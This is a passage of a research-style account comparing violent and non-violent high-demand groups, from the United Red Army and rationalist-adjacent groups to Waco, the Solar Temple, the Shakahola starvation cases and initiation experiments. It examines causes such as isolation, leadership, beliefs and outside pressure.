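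The police caught Mori and Nagata in mid-February. Five of the remaining members seized a mountain lodge, took a woman hostage and held out until 28 February. Two of the five were teenage brothers whose eldest brother had died in the purge. The younger, aged sixteen, was the first to tell the police about the killings. They thought he was hallucinating until they began to find bodies.

Some of the killers changed their minds once they were away from the group. Mori hanged himself in prison nearly a year later, on 1 January 1973, and Steinhoff believes he had finally understood what he had done. Hiroshi Sakaguchi, who led the five men at the lodge, could have gone free in 1975, when other Japanese radicals took hostages in Kuala Lumpur and demanded his release. Prisoners often have something to gain by expressing regret, but Sakaguchi gave up his freedom by refusing to leave, saying that violence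 had been the wrong way to pursue the struggle. A court later sentenced him to death.

### Brennan's ten interviews

The rationalist community is a network of people who try to think more clearly and act on their conclusions. It formed around the Sequences, a series of blog posts by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and many of its members fear that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the community, interviewed ten people who had been associated with groups in or around it. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) concentrates on three groups that went badly wrong.

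Leverage Research was an independent research organisation that tried to develop a complete theory of human psychology. Black Lotus, led by Brent Dill, was a camp at the Burning Man festival. Brennan reports allegations of rape against Dill. The Zizians are a loose group of vegan anarchists around Ziz LaSota, and investigators have linked them to six violent deaths. Outsiders invented the name, and the people it refers to do not accept that they are a group with a leader. Of the three, only the Zizians are comparable to the United Red Army in violence. The other two are useful because insiders could describe how their norms had changed.

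Brennan's interviewees included former partners, former clients and the father of a child's best friend. Because the community often distrusts outsiders, they were probably franker with Brennan than they would have been with a stranger. These ties may also have affected whom Brennan approached and whose account Brennan found most believable. Ten people spread over several groups can establish that something happened, especially if they describe it independently, and can suggest new causes, but they cannot show how often it happens. The interviewees were also looking back on groups whose fate they knew, as most survivors of Jonestown were.

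### Harm without a controlling leader

Leverage's researchers began with "Connection Theory", which was supposed to explain how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They drew charts of one another's minds and practised "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. This could do damage by itself, since someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship because of a passing irritation.

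When the theory turned out to be incomplete, some researchers at Leverage moved on to bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions, and they called these processes "demons". The word was a metaphor at first, but over time many of them became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. They had joined a research organisation, and there is no obvious point at which any of them chose to believe in magic. Eventually even deciding who should pick up the groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about demons. Leverage finally split into factions that fought one another with occult rituals.

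Interviewees who knew Leverage said that no single wrongdoer had caused the harm. In the worst research groups, everybody was both a victim and a perpetrator. A trainer might break someone down in a six-hour "debugging" session, then lie awake with panic attacks that her own sessions had caused. Rebecca Moore says much the same about Peoples Temple, where members informed on and beat one another, but the Temple also had Jones. If the interviewees are right, mutual harm can continue without someone like him.

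Several ordinary arrangements at Leverage made things worse. Researchers lived together, which saved money, and mostly dated and socialised within the organisation. Leverage also provided meals, transport and help in a mental health crisis, and even handled researchers' mail. Much of this was kind, but anyone who left could lose a home, a job, a therapist and most friends at once, and some who left found they could not cope outside. Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved those who were suffering or hurting others from one group to another. Research groups kept their work secret even from one another, so the healthier ones could not see what was going wrong elsewhere.

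Black Lotus fits the usual picture of a group dominated by its leader much better. Dill taught that people are selfish and deceive themselves about it, and he claimed to understand the group's ideas better than anyone else. If a follower objected to his behaviour, he consulted several others. Even if three told him he was wrong, he would send a fourth who agreed with him to talk to the objector. One interviewee remembered wonderful experiences when Dill was away, and Brennan concludes that the group would have been fine without him.

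Removing the leader would therefore have helped one of these groups and possibly not the other. A group without a leader does not necessarily go wrong, either. When Applewhite and Nettles went into hiding in 1975, most of the families their followers travelled in became more equal, and people continued to leave easily. Unlike Leverage, those families did not provide anyone with a salary, a home and therapy.

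### Work that outsiders can judge

Brennan asked each interviewee what daily life in the group had been like. People from the troubled groups remembered constant talk about psychology and one another. One described tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down one's comrades. Former residents of Benton House, a demanding shared house for young rationalists that turned out well, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job, and scrambling thirty eggs in a wok.

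The same difference appeared inside Leverage. Research groups with practical goals, such as the one that developed a cryptocurrency, tended to stay functional. Colleagues saw the groups that spent their time on long debugging sessions as more cult-like. This comparison is better than one between unrelated groups because all of these groups belonged to the same organisation.

Brennan thinks an external goal steadies a group because its members either achieve it or do not, and that without one, their beliefs can drift far from reality before anything corrects them. The Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches workshops on clear thinking, had an external check even though its business is psychology. It tested most new techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour each and dropped those that did not seem to make people happier or better off.

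Members of the United Red Army, for example, went into the mountains to train for a war, but there was nobody to fight there. They spent the winter examining one another's characters, a practice they called *sōkatsu*, and had no way to find out whether it produced better soldiers.

Other groups show that work alone is not enough. Jonestown's residents farmed for up to eleven hours a day, Aum ran an engineering company, and Heaven's Gate designed websites for a living. Heaven's Gate's clients could judge its websites without asking about its belief in the Next Level. Black Lotus itself had a demanding practical project, and one member was proud of having led the team of a dozen people who built its camp. Outside work seems to correct only the beliefs that it tests. It may also help by taking up members' time and putting them in contact with people who might notice that something is wrong.

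The causation may also run the other way. A group that is falling apart has more quarrels to discuss, and distressed people may seek out groups that will talk with them at length about their distress. Leverage moved struggling researchers from group to group, so the most troubled people could have ended up in the psychology groups for reasons unrelated to what those groups did. Brennan's interviews cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

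### Beliefs, isolation and the Zizian prosecutions

Many academics treat the beliefs of abusive groups as excuses for what isolation or a manipulative leader has already caused. Most of Brennan's interviewees, however, thought the beliefs were the main cause, though they accepted that isolation had made things worse. Their view deserves some weight because people who blame their own beliefs accept more responsibility than those who blame a manipulator.

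Brennan applies this explanation most firmly to the Zizians but admits it is speculative in their case, because Brennan had no former members to ask. A former associate, who says they broke off contact in 2022, has since spoken to the press. No court had reached a verdict on any of the killings by the autumn of 2026.

| Date | Deaths | State of the case in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, an associate of LaSota, whom the landlord Curtis Lind shot during an alleged attack on him in California | Two alleged attackers face murder charges, on the theory that their attack led to her death; trial due in January 2027 |
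| December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko, at home in Pennsylvania | Prosecutors charged their daughter, an associate of LaSota, with murder in June 2026 |
| 17 January 2025 | Lind, an expected witness in the California case | Prosecutors have charged Maximilian Snyder with murder |
| 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a US Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, an associate of LaSota, in a shootout in Vermont | Teresa Youngblut has pleaded not guilty; prosecutors are seeking the death penalty |

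Fortune (2026) reported in February that seven members were awaiting trial in three states. The cases have moved slowly. Vermont Business Magazine's *Defense seeks court order directing preservation of evidence* (2026) reports a July complaint from Youngblut's lawyer that he had received only limited evidence after eighteen months. LaSota has pleaded not guilty to a federal gun charge, and in March 2026 a judge ordered an assessment of whether she was fit to stand trial.

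According to Brennan, the Zizians held an unusual version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, under which a person should always escalate when threatened. The usual argument for such a policy is that people who never give in to threats give others no reason to threaten them. The policy deters threats only if the other side knows about it and believes it, and a border agent making a traffic stop is unlikely to have known about it.

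Brennan's best evidence is that the Zizians had argued for this theory for years before the first alleged attack. Snyder also seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, so nobody had much opportunity to control him. If the charge against him is true, his case would be strong evidence that ideas can lead to violence without a closed group. But other people read the same blog, and many rationalists discuss related decision theories without hurting anyone, so the beliefs cannot be enough on their own to cause violence.

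There is also evidence of isolation. Several people told Brennan that the main sign of someone becoming a Zizian was disappearing from the internet for months. Bauckholt and Youngblut had reportedly cut off their friends well before the shootout, one in the autumn of 2023 and the other in May 2024. The group had also fallen out with the wider rationalist community after a 2019 protest that ended in arrests. Brennan thinks isolation made the group's theory seem more plausible, and that its sleep practices made members less able to reason about it. The group believed that one half of the brain could sleep while the other stayed awake.

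### Whether intelligence protects

Intelligence does not make people immune to groups like these. Fortune describes the Zizians as highly intelligent computer scientists. Bauckholt had won a gold medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils, and worked as a trader in New York. Aum's doctors and Japan's student radicals were also well educated.

It may even create some risks of its own. Rationalists value "taking ideas seriously", which means following a belief to its conclusions and acting on them. A mistaken theory can therefore do them more damage than it would do someone who only wrote a thesis about it. Many rationalists also distrust conventional experts, but few people can work out everything for themselves. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew people in both Leverage and the Zizians, told Brennan that rationalists "do outsource their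 thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities". High stakes add to the danger, because almost any sacrifice looks small beside the extinction of humanity. Dill persuaded some followers to devote themselves to curing his depression on the grounds that he would achieve extraordinary things once he was well.

These cases do not show that clever people are more likely than others to join destructive groups. Nobody has counted how many groups of educated people stay harmless, and a murder with a philosophical justification attracts more attention than one without. One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". The same willingness to depart from accepted opinion also led rationalists to take COVID-19 seriously early.

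Having somewhere else to go may matter more than intelligence. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows members of many such groups, told Brennan that people can have very different experiences of the same group, depending partly on whether they felt secure enough to object or leave. Many members of the troubled groups were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay rent. Mike Blume was also depressed, lonely and out of work when he moved into Benton House, and he believed that the future of the universe depended on his getting out of bed to learn programming. But the house helped him learn skills he could use elsewhere, and he now works as a programmer.

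Brennan also suggests that rationalists consider adopting "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold even when someone has a very good argument for breaking them. Such rules are useful in a group of people who are good at arguing, because members can follow them without having to win the argument. But members still have to recognise that an act is one the rule forbids. Asahara called murder *poa*, and the leaders on Mount Haruna could have agreed that killing a comrade was wrong while insisting that defeatism had killed all twelve.

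## Comparing groups that turned violent with those that did not

We can use the records of the groups described so far to trace how members came to accept killing, but not to estimate how often the same steps lead to it. Suppose that only one in ten of the 4,500 religious organisations in Inform's files combined a charismatic leader with heavy demands on members. That would make 450 groups, compared with the six well-known cases that dominate research on violence. Anyone who predicted killing from those two features would be wrong almost 99 times in 100. The one-in-ten figure is a guess, and some killings get little attention from scholars, but the proportion of such groups that killed would still be low even if the true number of violent groups were several times higher.

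Most groups of this kind lose members steadily and end without violence. The best figures on how people join and leave are for the Unification Church, which the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon founded in 1954. The public called its members "Moonies".

### How few people joined and stayed

In the 1970s the Unification Church attracted young, well-educated people in the West, who gave up promising careers to raise funds on the street and sometimes married a stranger whom Moon had chosen for them. Barker (2018) recalls in *The Unification Church* that parents could explain this only as the result of an almost irresistible form of brainwashing. Some paid large sums to have their adult children kidnapped and "deprogrammed".

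Eileen Barker tested that explanation by studying people who attended the church's workshops as well as those who joined. In 1978 and 1979 she collected questionnaires from 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, according to BRIN, an archive of British religious statistics. The church had a few hundred British members at most, so she probably reached a large share of them. The people who attended but did not join are the most useful part of the study because they went through the same persuasion.

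The persuasion was intense. Members never left a guest alone, and in San Francisco they gave Barker a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend". But The Spectator (1984), reviewing her findings, reported that only 10 per cent of those who volunteered for a two-day workshop joined for more than a week, and only 4 per cent were full-time members two years later.

The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found much the same when he tested people during a 21-day series of workshops. In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), he reported that 71 per cent left after the first two days and 9 per cent eventually joined. The joiners believed the church's teaching no more strongly than the people who dropped out late, and felt no closer to the group, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. Similarly, Robert Balch noticed that newcomers to the group that became Heaven's Gate often left because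 they missed someone.

Few outsiders realised how many people were leaving. Barker thinks the church never had more than a few thousand members in the West in the late 1970s and 1980s, although both the church and its opponents claimed far more. The church counted converts more carefully than defectors, and its opponents wanted to show that it was a serious threat that nobody could escape without help.

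### Costly rules and long-lived communes

Rosabeth Moss Kanter studied commitment by comparing whole groups instead of individual members. She examined thirty nineteenth-century American communes and counted nine as successful because they had lasted at least twenty-five years, about one generation. The successful communes used more of the six kinds of commitment mechanism she identified, which included sacrifice and surrender.

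*Measuring Success in Intentional Communities* (Rubin, Willis and Ludwig, 2019) brings together several weaknesses that later scholars found in this comparison. Kanter counted practices, which does not measure how strongly each one bound people. She recorded a commune as celibate if it had been celibate at any time. She also tested only whether communes with more practices passed the twenty-five-year mark, not whether they lasted longer in years. When John Hall reanalysed her data in 1988, he found that commitment was strongest where members shared an ethnic background, or where they believed in otherworldly powers and directed their rituals towards them. Many of the long-lived communes began as sects that had emigrated together from Europe, and their members may have accepted strict rules because they were already close.

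Kanter's test of success also doesn't measure whether a group is safe. Heaven's Gate would narrowly pass it, since its members died twenty-five years after its founders met.

Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, recorded the rituals and restrictions that eighty-three communes of the same century imposed, to see whether the more demanding communes survived longer. In the theory they tested, strict rules work partly by screening out people who are not committed. The biologist David Sloan Wilson gives the example of a painful initiation, which nobody would go through without meaning to stay. If the theory is right, religious communes should outlast secular ones only because they demand more.

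The religious communes did last longer than the secular ones, and the more demanding religious communes lasted longest. But extra demands did little to help secular communes last, which the simple form of the theory does not predict. Rees (2009), in *Why religious communes succeed and secular ones fail*, suggests that a secular commune can reward people only in this life, so its members soon notice if they are giving up more than they get. Members who expect their reward after death cannot make that comparison while alive.

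The Shakers, one of the nine communities Kanter classed as successful, required celibacy, confession and the surrender of property, yet they were pacifists. Strict rules may still make a dangerous group more dangerous by filtering out people who would have objected.

Communes as a whole are also a poor comparison for Jonestown. Rubin and colleagues surveyed 215 present-day communities and found that only ten followed a single leader, while 139 made decisions by consensus. The survey covered only communities listed in a public directory, which is unlikely to include a secretive group under a domineering leader. Even so, most people who live communally evidently do not live under a leader like Jones.

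### What remains of the brainwashing thesis

The idea of brainwashing dates from the 1950s, when Americans tried to explain why some prisoners of war in Korea had cooperated with their captors. Twenty years later, the psychologist Margaret Singer and others applied it to new religions, and Singer testified for former members who sued them. The strong form of the thesis is that a group can use certain techniques to overpower almost anyone's will. Nine out of ten guests at Unification Church workshops went home, so this was not true of that church. In 1990 a federal court in California refused to hear Singer's evidence on brainwashing, partly because scientists did not generally accept the theory.

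The brainwashing thesis still has defenders, and the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki, who wrote *Exit Cost Analysis*, gave the most careful reply. He argued that critics had refuted a claim about recruitment, whereas brainwashing concerns people who have already joined. In his account, it changes a person's beliefs and sense of self so thoroughly that leaving becomes very painful, though not impossible. Brainwashing takes a lot of effort, so leaders use it only on a small core of members whom they want to obey without supervision. A group could therefore lose most of its recruits and still brainwash some of those who stay.

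This accounts for the workshop figures and for most of the members who left within two years, since few of them would have reached the core. The theory then has to be tested on core members, and the evidence there is mixed. In Peoples Temple, Tim Stoen, Deborah Blakey and Teri Buford all held positions of trust, and all of them left. Yoshihiro Inoue turned against Asahara soon after being arrested. But two members of Heaven's Gate killed themselves after the rest of the group was dead, when nobody was left to pressure them.

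Unless Zablocki could have identified beforehand the last two as fully brainwashed and the first four as not, his theory only describes what each of them did. What members stood to lose by leaving explains most of the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. Blakey gave up her friends and her work when she left, and had reason to fear for her safety. Someone in her position might have stayed for those reasons alone, with her judgement intact, as Tish Leroy apparently did.

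### Pressure from inside and outside

Most scholars who compare violent groups no longer look for a single cause. In *Sects and Violence* (1995), the sociologist Thomas Robbins and the psychologist Dick Anthony sorted the causes into internal and external ones. The internal causes are a belief that the world is about to end, a charismatic leader, and an organisation that controls members' whole lives and divides humanity into good and evil. The external causes are hostility and real or imagined persecution. Violence becomes more likely when both kinds are present.

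The Unification Church is hard for this theory to explain. Its members believed Moon was the messiah and gave him most of their waking hours. The church also had many enemies. In a late-1970s survey of just over a thousand Americans about 155 public figures, only 1 per cent admired Moon, and no one on the list scored lower. Yet the church did not respond with killing, even when deprogrammers kidnapped his followers and the United States imprisoned him for tax offences in 1984.

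The Unification Church did lack one item on the list, the expectation that the present world would be destroyed. Moon taught that his followers would help God to build a perfect world without such destruction coming first. Catherine Wessinger regards this difference as important. In *1978-Jonestown*, a chapter of her book *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (2000), she describes Jones's teaching as "catastrophic" because he expected a nuclear war from which only the chosen would emerge. But she also thinks that the Temple could have developed a more hopeful outlook in the mid-1970s, when its political work was going well and Jones chaired San Francisco's housing authority. If so, a group's expectations of the future may depend partly on how its dealings with outsiders are going.

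### Conflict with opponents and the siege at Waco

*Apocalypse Observed* (2000), by John Hall, Philip Schuyler and Sylvaine Trinh, attributes the violence to groups' dealings with outsiders. In the sequence it describes, former members and relatives organise against a group, then persuade reporters and later officials that it is dangerous. The group's leaders treat each new inquiry as proof of a conspiracy, and eventually they face a choice between submitting to an authority they consider evil and some kind of violence.

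Jonestown was the model for this theory, but Jones first talked of mass suicide in 1973, before the Concerned Relatives existed, which has been the weak point in applying the theory there. *1978-Jonestown* partly fills this gap. The *San Francisco Examiner* began printing critical stories about the Temple in 1972, and in 1973 somebody set fire to the Temple's San Francisco building, probably out of racism. Jones therefore had some real enemies when the eight young members left, though none of these enemies had demanded anything that would explain a plan for mass suicide.

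The theory fits the Branch Davidians better. They were an offshoot of the Seventh-day Adventists. Their leader, David Koresh, gathered his own followers in the mid-1980s and then took over the community's old home, Mount Carmel, outside Waco, Texas. A former member, Marc Breault, campaigned against him for years. On 28 February 1993 federal agents raided Mount Carmel to search for illegal weapons, and four agents and six Davidians died. The FBI besieged the building for 51 days, then used armoured vehicles to pump in tear gas. More than seventy people died that day as the building burned.

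Koresh's followers had stored guns and expected a final battle, but they had not killed anyone before the raid. Hall argues that former members' warnings of a mass suicide helped convince the planners that a siege would be too dangerous, and that the memory of Jonestown thus contributed to the choice of an armed raid. A standoff in Montana three years later suggests that tactics mattered. FBI agents surrounded the Freemen, an armed group that rejected the government's authority, but kept their distance for 81 days, and the standoff ended without a shooting.

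Outside pressure does not explain everything that happened at Waco. In 2000, special counsel John Danforth concluded that Davidians had started the fires and shot some of their own people, including children. Thirty-five people had left during the siege, so those still inside on the last day had turned down several chances to leave, or their parents had done so for them.

Hall and his colleagues accept that some groups do not follow their sequence. They treat Heaven's Gate as a different pattern, in which members see death as a passage to a better place and need little or no provocation from opponents. This is sensible, but it limits the conflict theory to cases where there was a conflict.

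### Fragile groups and threatened leaders

Wessinger sorts groups by how the violence started. Outsiders attack an "assaulted" group because they misunderstand or fear it, and the Branch Davidians are her main recent example. A "revolutionary" group believes it has to use violence to overthrow the existing order. A "fragile" group starts the violence itself, because internal problems and outside opposition together threaten what she calls its "ultimate concern", the goal that matters most to its members. At Jonestown this was the survival of the community, and in her account members came to accept any means of saving it. She also holds members partly responsible for Jones, writing that he "became evil because the people around him permitted and assisted him".

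Wessinger recognises that the categories can overlap. The United Red Army had revolutionary aims, but all the people it killed on Mount Haruna were its own members, which is how a fragile group behaves. The harder problem is that fragility is easiest to see afterwards. By August 1989 Aum had several thousand members and legal recognition as a religion. An outsider would have called it robust, because the two deaths that made it fragile were secret.

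Lorne Dawson offered a more specific theory of what goes wrong in a 2002 essay on crises of charismatic legitimacy. He started from Weber's observation that a charismatic leader has to keep proving himself. The leader must stay impressive to people who see him every day, keep devoted followers from becoming fanatical, prevent officials from taking over his authority, and supply new successes. A leader who is failing at this may increase his demands, invent new enemies, drive out doubters or move the group somewhere remote. Each step makes him safer for a time but removes someone or something that might have restrained him.

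The Order of the Solar Temple, a group in Switzerland, France and Quebec, fits this theory very well. Joseph Di Mambro and the homeopathic doctor Luc Jouret founded it in 1984. Its members, many of them prosperous and well educated, believed that spiritual masters appeared to them during ceremonies. Tony Dutoit, a member who had helped produce these apparitions with lights and projections, began to tell others about the trick. Di Mambro's son also discovered it. Members left, and some wanted their money back. Di Mambro was ill, and the young daughter whom he had presented as a "cosmic child" was starting to disobey him.

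On 30 September 1994 members murdered Dutoit, his wife and their baby son in Quebec, after Di Mambro had declared the baby to be the Antichrist. Within a week, another fifty people were dead in Quebec and Switzerland, including both leaders. Letters they left behind called the deaths a "transit" to another world, but many of the dead had bullet wounds. The group had also faced outside pressure. Police in Quebec had arrested Jouret's associates in 1993 for trying to buy pistols with silencers, and newspapers had covered the case heavily. But the courts imposed only light penalties, and the first people to die were a family that could expose the fraud.

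Sixteen more members of the Solar Temple died in France in December 1995 and five in Quebec in March 1997. Dawson's theory cannot explain these later deaths, because the leaders whose standing had been in danger were already dead. By then, members no longer needed the leaders to sustain their belief in a "transit".

Threats to the leader's position also help explain Aum's actions after Majima's death and the rivalry between Mori and Nagata. They explain less about Waco, where Koresh's followers were not in revolt when the agents arrived.

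### The Shakahola judgments

All these theories date from 1995 to 2002, and the people who proposed them already knew how the main cases had ended. A set of deaths in Kenya two decades later is therefore a fairer test of the theories. Courts in Mombasa ruled on hundreds of those deaths in the autumn of 2026.

Paul Mackenzie founded the Good News International Church in 2003 and preached in the coastal town of Malindi. The Jerusalem Post's *Kenyan cult leader sentenced to 200 years in prison for murdering children* reports that police searched his premises in 2017. The authorities closed his church in 2019, and he moved to the nearby Shakahola forest. Prosecutors said he told his followers that they and their children would reach heaven before the end of the world if they starved themselves. Police began uncovering graves in April 2023, and Kenya's human rights commission has counted 448 bodies.

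On 19 October 2026 the High Court convicted Mackenzie and 28 others of murdering 190 children and one adult. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the defence had argued that the victims fasted voluntarily, but Judge Diana Kavedza rejected this. On 6 November she sentenced Mackenzie to 200 years in prison.

Her findings describe an organised process. She found that Mackenzie arranged for followers to move into the forest and led meetings where he told them to fast to death, starting with the children, allAfrica reported after the sentencing. He sent instructions through village elders and presided over burials, which members allegedly called weddings. Starvation killed 183 of the 191 victims in the case. The other eight, all children, were strangled, suffocated or beaten to death, and members used violence on children who resisted or tried to run away. Enos Amanya, who was in charge of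 security in the forest, admitted all 191 murders, according to Nation's *Setback for DPP as court declines to recall witness in Shakahola case*.

On 27 November a second court, which dealt with adult victims, found Mackenzie guilty of the manslaughter of 123 followers who died between January 2021 and September 2023. allAfrica's *Kenyan Starvation Cult Leader Convicted Over Further 123 Deaths* (2026) quotes the magistrate Alex Ithuku's finding that Mackenzie decided "the order in which people were to die" and sent them to "secluded fasting places". The court also convicted 29 others, including Mackenzie's wife, and acquitted 60. Prosecutors intend to appeal against the acquittals, and one of Mackenzie's lawyers says he will appeal against the conviction. Mackenzie maintains that he forced nobody to fast.

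According to The New Statesman's *Paul Mackenzie convicted of manslaughter of 123 Shakahola followers* (2026), the prosecution said the children were to die first, then the women, then the men, and Mackenzie last. Jones also had the children killed first, but the deaths at Jonestown took one evening, while parents in the forest had time to think about what they had done. A mother who stopped fasting after her child's death would have had to accept that the child had died for nothing. If she carried on, she could believe she would soon see the child again. Because Mackenzie was to die last, he never had to prove that he was willing to die, and he was alive when the police came.

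Kavedza noted that after three years in custody, most of the convicted followers still professed the beliefs behind the killings, and several had lost more than one child. She decided against the death penalty partly because some of them saw death as a way to rejoin their children. A defender of the brainwashing thesis could cite their persistence as evidence of a lasting change. But ordinary people might also hold on to such beliefs if the only alternative were to admit that they had starved their own children. Mackenzie's son Dan, who lost a younger brother in Shakahola, did not go there himself because he had stopped believing and left the church.

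Robbins and Anthony's combination of internal and external causes fits these events, though it would fit many harmless churches too. The conflict theory fits only in part. The state acted against Mackenzie, but more than a year passed between the closure of his church and the first deaths in the case, and nobody was besieging the forest. The judgments, as reported, describe no challenge to his authority from within, so they offer little support for Dawson's theory unless the loss of the church counts as such a challenge. Seclusion explains more here than in any other case. In Malindi, neighbours and relatives would have noticed starving children. The authorities closed the church without following what its members did next, and so may have helped to move them out of sight.

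Prosecutors have also charged Mackenzie and seven others over deaths at Chakama, a second site, according to The Star (2026). Police found bodies there in 2025, when he had been in custody for two years, and the death toll has reached 52. He has pleaded not guilty. If those people died after his arrest, the practice continued in his absence, as it did in the Solar Temple.

### Groups that stopped

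The theories would be easier to judge if scholars had studied more groups that came close to violence and then drew back. One such group was the Oneida Community, another of Kanter's successes. John Humphrey Noyes founded it in New York State in 1848. Its two to three hundred members shared all property and considered every man married to every woman. Noyes and a committee decided which of them could have children. In sessions of "mutual criticism", a member sat in silence while others described his or her faults.

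By 1879 Noyes faced most of the problems that appear in theories of violence. Clergymen were campaigning against Oneida, younger members were questioning his authority, and he feared prosecution over his sexual relations with girls. He had harmed people, but he did not ask anyone to die for him. He fled to Canada in June and soon advised his followers to give up group marriage. On 1 January 1881 they turned the commune into a company and each member received shares, so those who had given their property to the community could let it end without losing everything.

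The Unification Church came closer to serious violence than its critics or admirers usually mention. According to Barker, a young member from Zimbabwe claimed in 1988 to embody Moon's dead son, and Moon at first endorsed the claim. The young man made members confess their sins to him and punished them harshly. One of his beatings put Bo Hi Pak, a close aide of Moon, in hospital. Eventually Moon announced that his son's spirit had gone back to the spirit world, and the man returned to Africa.

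Aum was also beating members in 1988, and for similarly spiritual reasons. Moon's church was luckier in that Barker records no deaths from its beatings, so Moon had none to conceal. But Moon also used his authority to stop the violence, and he did so in a way that let everyone, including himself, avoid admitting they had been deceived.

A leader can even survive a public admission of failure. Hon-Ming Chen, the leader of the Taiwanese group Chen Tao, predicted that God would appear on television across America in March 1998. When this did not happen, Chen told reporters that they could regard his predictions as nonsense and offered to let people stone or crucify him. Nobody accepted the offer, and many of his followers went home to Taiwan.

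In all three groups, the leader had a way to back down and took it. Jones and Asahara may have lacked one, or they may have had one and refused it, as Asahara did when he dropped the idea of dissolving Aum. We cannot tell which from three examples chosen for their peaceful endings.

### How long the groups took

The table gives the year of each stage, with the number of years since the group's founding in brackets. Seclusion is when a large part of the group, or its most committed members, began to live apart. The end is the last killing or group suicide, the police action that broke up the group, or its dissolution. Oneida is included for comparison.

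| Group | Founding | Seclusion | First killing or group suicide | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peoples Temple | 1954 | 1977 (23) | 1978 (24) | 1978 (24) |
| Heaven's Gate | 1972 | 1976 (4) | 1997 (25) | 1997 (25) |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 1984 | 1988 (4), renunciants only | 1989 (5) | 1995 (11) |
| Solar Temple | 1984 | Never fully | 1994 (10) | 1997 (13) |
| Branch Davidians under Koresh | About 1985 | About 1985 (0) | 1993 (8), during the raid | 1993 (8) |
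| Good News International | 2003 | 2019 (16) | 2021 (18), earliest in the manslaughter case | 2023 (20) |
| United Red Army | July 1971 | November 1971 (4 months) | August 1971 (1 month) | February 1972 (7 months) |
| Oneida Community | 1848 | 1848 (0), but open to visitors | None | 1881 (33) |

Some of these dates are debatable. The United Red Army appears to have turned violent very quickly because the count starts with the merger, but one of the two groups that merged dated from 1969, and both had already taken up arms. Heaven's Gate would be three years younger if the count began with its first group of followers.

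Every violent group in the table had one or two leaders whom members could not overrule. Each also had a belief that gave some deaths a purpose, whether salvation, escape or the making of better revolutionaries. In each group, the members closest to the leaders had given up so much that they would have lost most of what they had if they left. Oneida and many other peaceful groups also had leaders and members like these. A belief that gives some deaths a purpose is less common, but several large religions honour martyrs and hardly any of their congregations kill.

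Other conditions that people often consider essential were missing in at least one case. The United Red Army had no religion. Heaven's Gate had no serious enemies and did not punish people for leaving. Most members of the Solar Temple lived in ordinary houses and went to work. A group can also turn violent without an earlier murder to hide, since Koresh's followers had not killed anyone before the agents came, and the first killings at Jonestown took place on the last day.

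The time between seclusion and the first deaths also varied widely. It was about six months in Aum, about a year in Peoples Temple, about two years at Shakahola and twenty-one years in Heaven's Gate. This variation suggests that living apart is not enough to make a group's norms escalate at a steady rate.

Groups that turned violent soon after withdrawing were usually in trouble before they withdrew. Jones left California as a magazine prepared to expose him, Mackenzie went into the forest after the authorities closed his church, and the United Red Army was hiding from the police. Part of the apparent effect of seclusion may therefore come from whatever drove the group to seclude itself. Nobody was pursuing Heaven's Gate when it withdrew in 1976, and its members spent the next two decades following rules on daily matters such as pancakes and toothpaste.

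## Experiments on commitment, obedience and false agreement

Members of strict groups may be loyal because the group's demands make them more loyal, or because only loyal people accept such demands. An experimenter can separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to harsh or mild demands. Psychologists have run experiments on most of the processes that writers use to explain groups like Peoples Temple and Aum. Some of the famous results have held up much better than others when the experiments were repeated.

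### Painful initiations

Aronson and Mills (1959), in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group*, tested whether people like a group more because they suffered to join it. The 63 participants were college women who had agreed to discuss the psychology of sex. A third first had to read twelve obscene words and two explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, supposedly to prove that they could talk freely. Another third read milder words, such as "virgin" and "petting", and the rest read nothing. Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was her new group. She actually heard a recording of three students talking haltingly about sexual behaviour in animals, which the experimenters had made as dull as they could.

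The women rated the discussion and the people in it on seventeen scales. The totals averaged 195 after the severe initiation, 171 after the mild one and 167 after none. Aronson and Mills attributed the result to cognitive dissonance. A woman who had embarrassed herself to hear a worthless discussion could feel better by deciding it was interesting.

Later laboratory studies gave partial support. Gerard and Mathewson (1966), in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, used electric shocks in place of embarrassing words and found a similar effect. Kamau (2012), in *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, repeated the original experiment with seventy people and paid about half of them a reward for finishing. Those who received the reward identified with the group more, even though it gave them an outside reason for what they went through and so should have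 left them with less to justify.

Studies of real initiations have supported the theory less. Lodewijkx and Syroit (2001), in *Affiliation During Naturalistic Severe and Mild Initiations*, compared newcomers to two Dutch student organisations. One began with about a week at a campsite, where the women had new names, identical bag-like clothes and no watches. They dug ditches, slept and ate little, and stood through roll-calls that could last four hours. The other organisation let newcomers drink and keep their names and clothes. The harsh initiation did not make people like their group more. Newcomers who felt miserable liked their group less, and those who often stopped to chat with someone liked it more. The two organisations differed in size, politics and the sex of their members, so this comparison is less controlled than a laboratory one.

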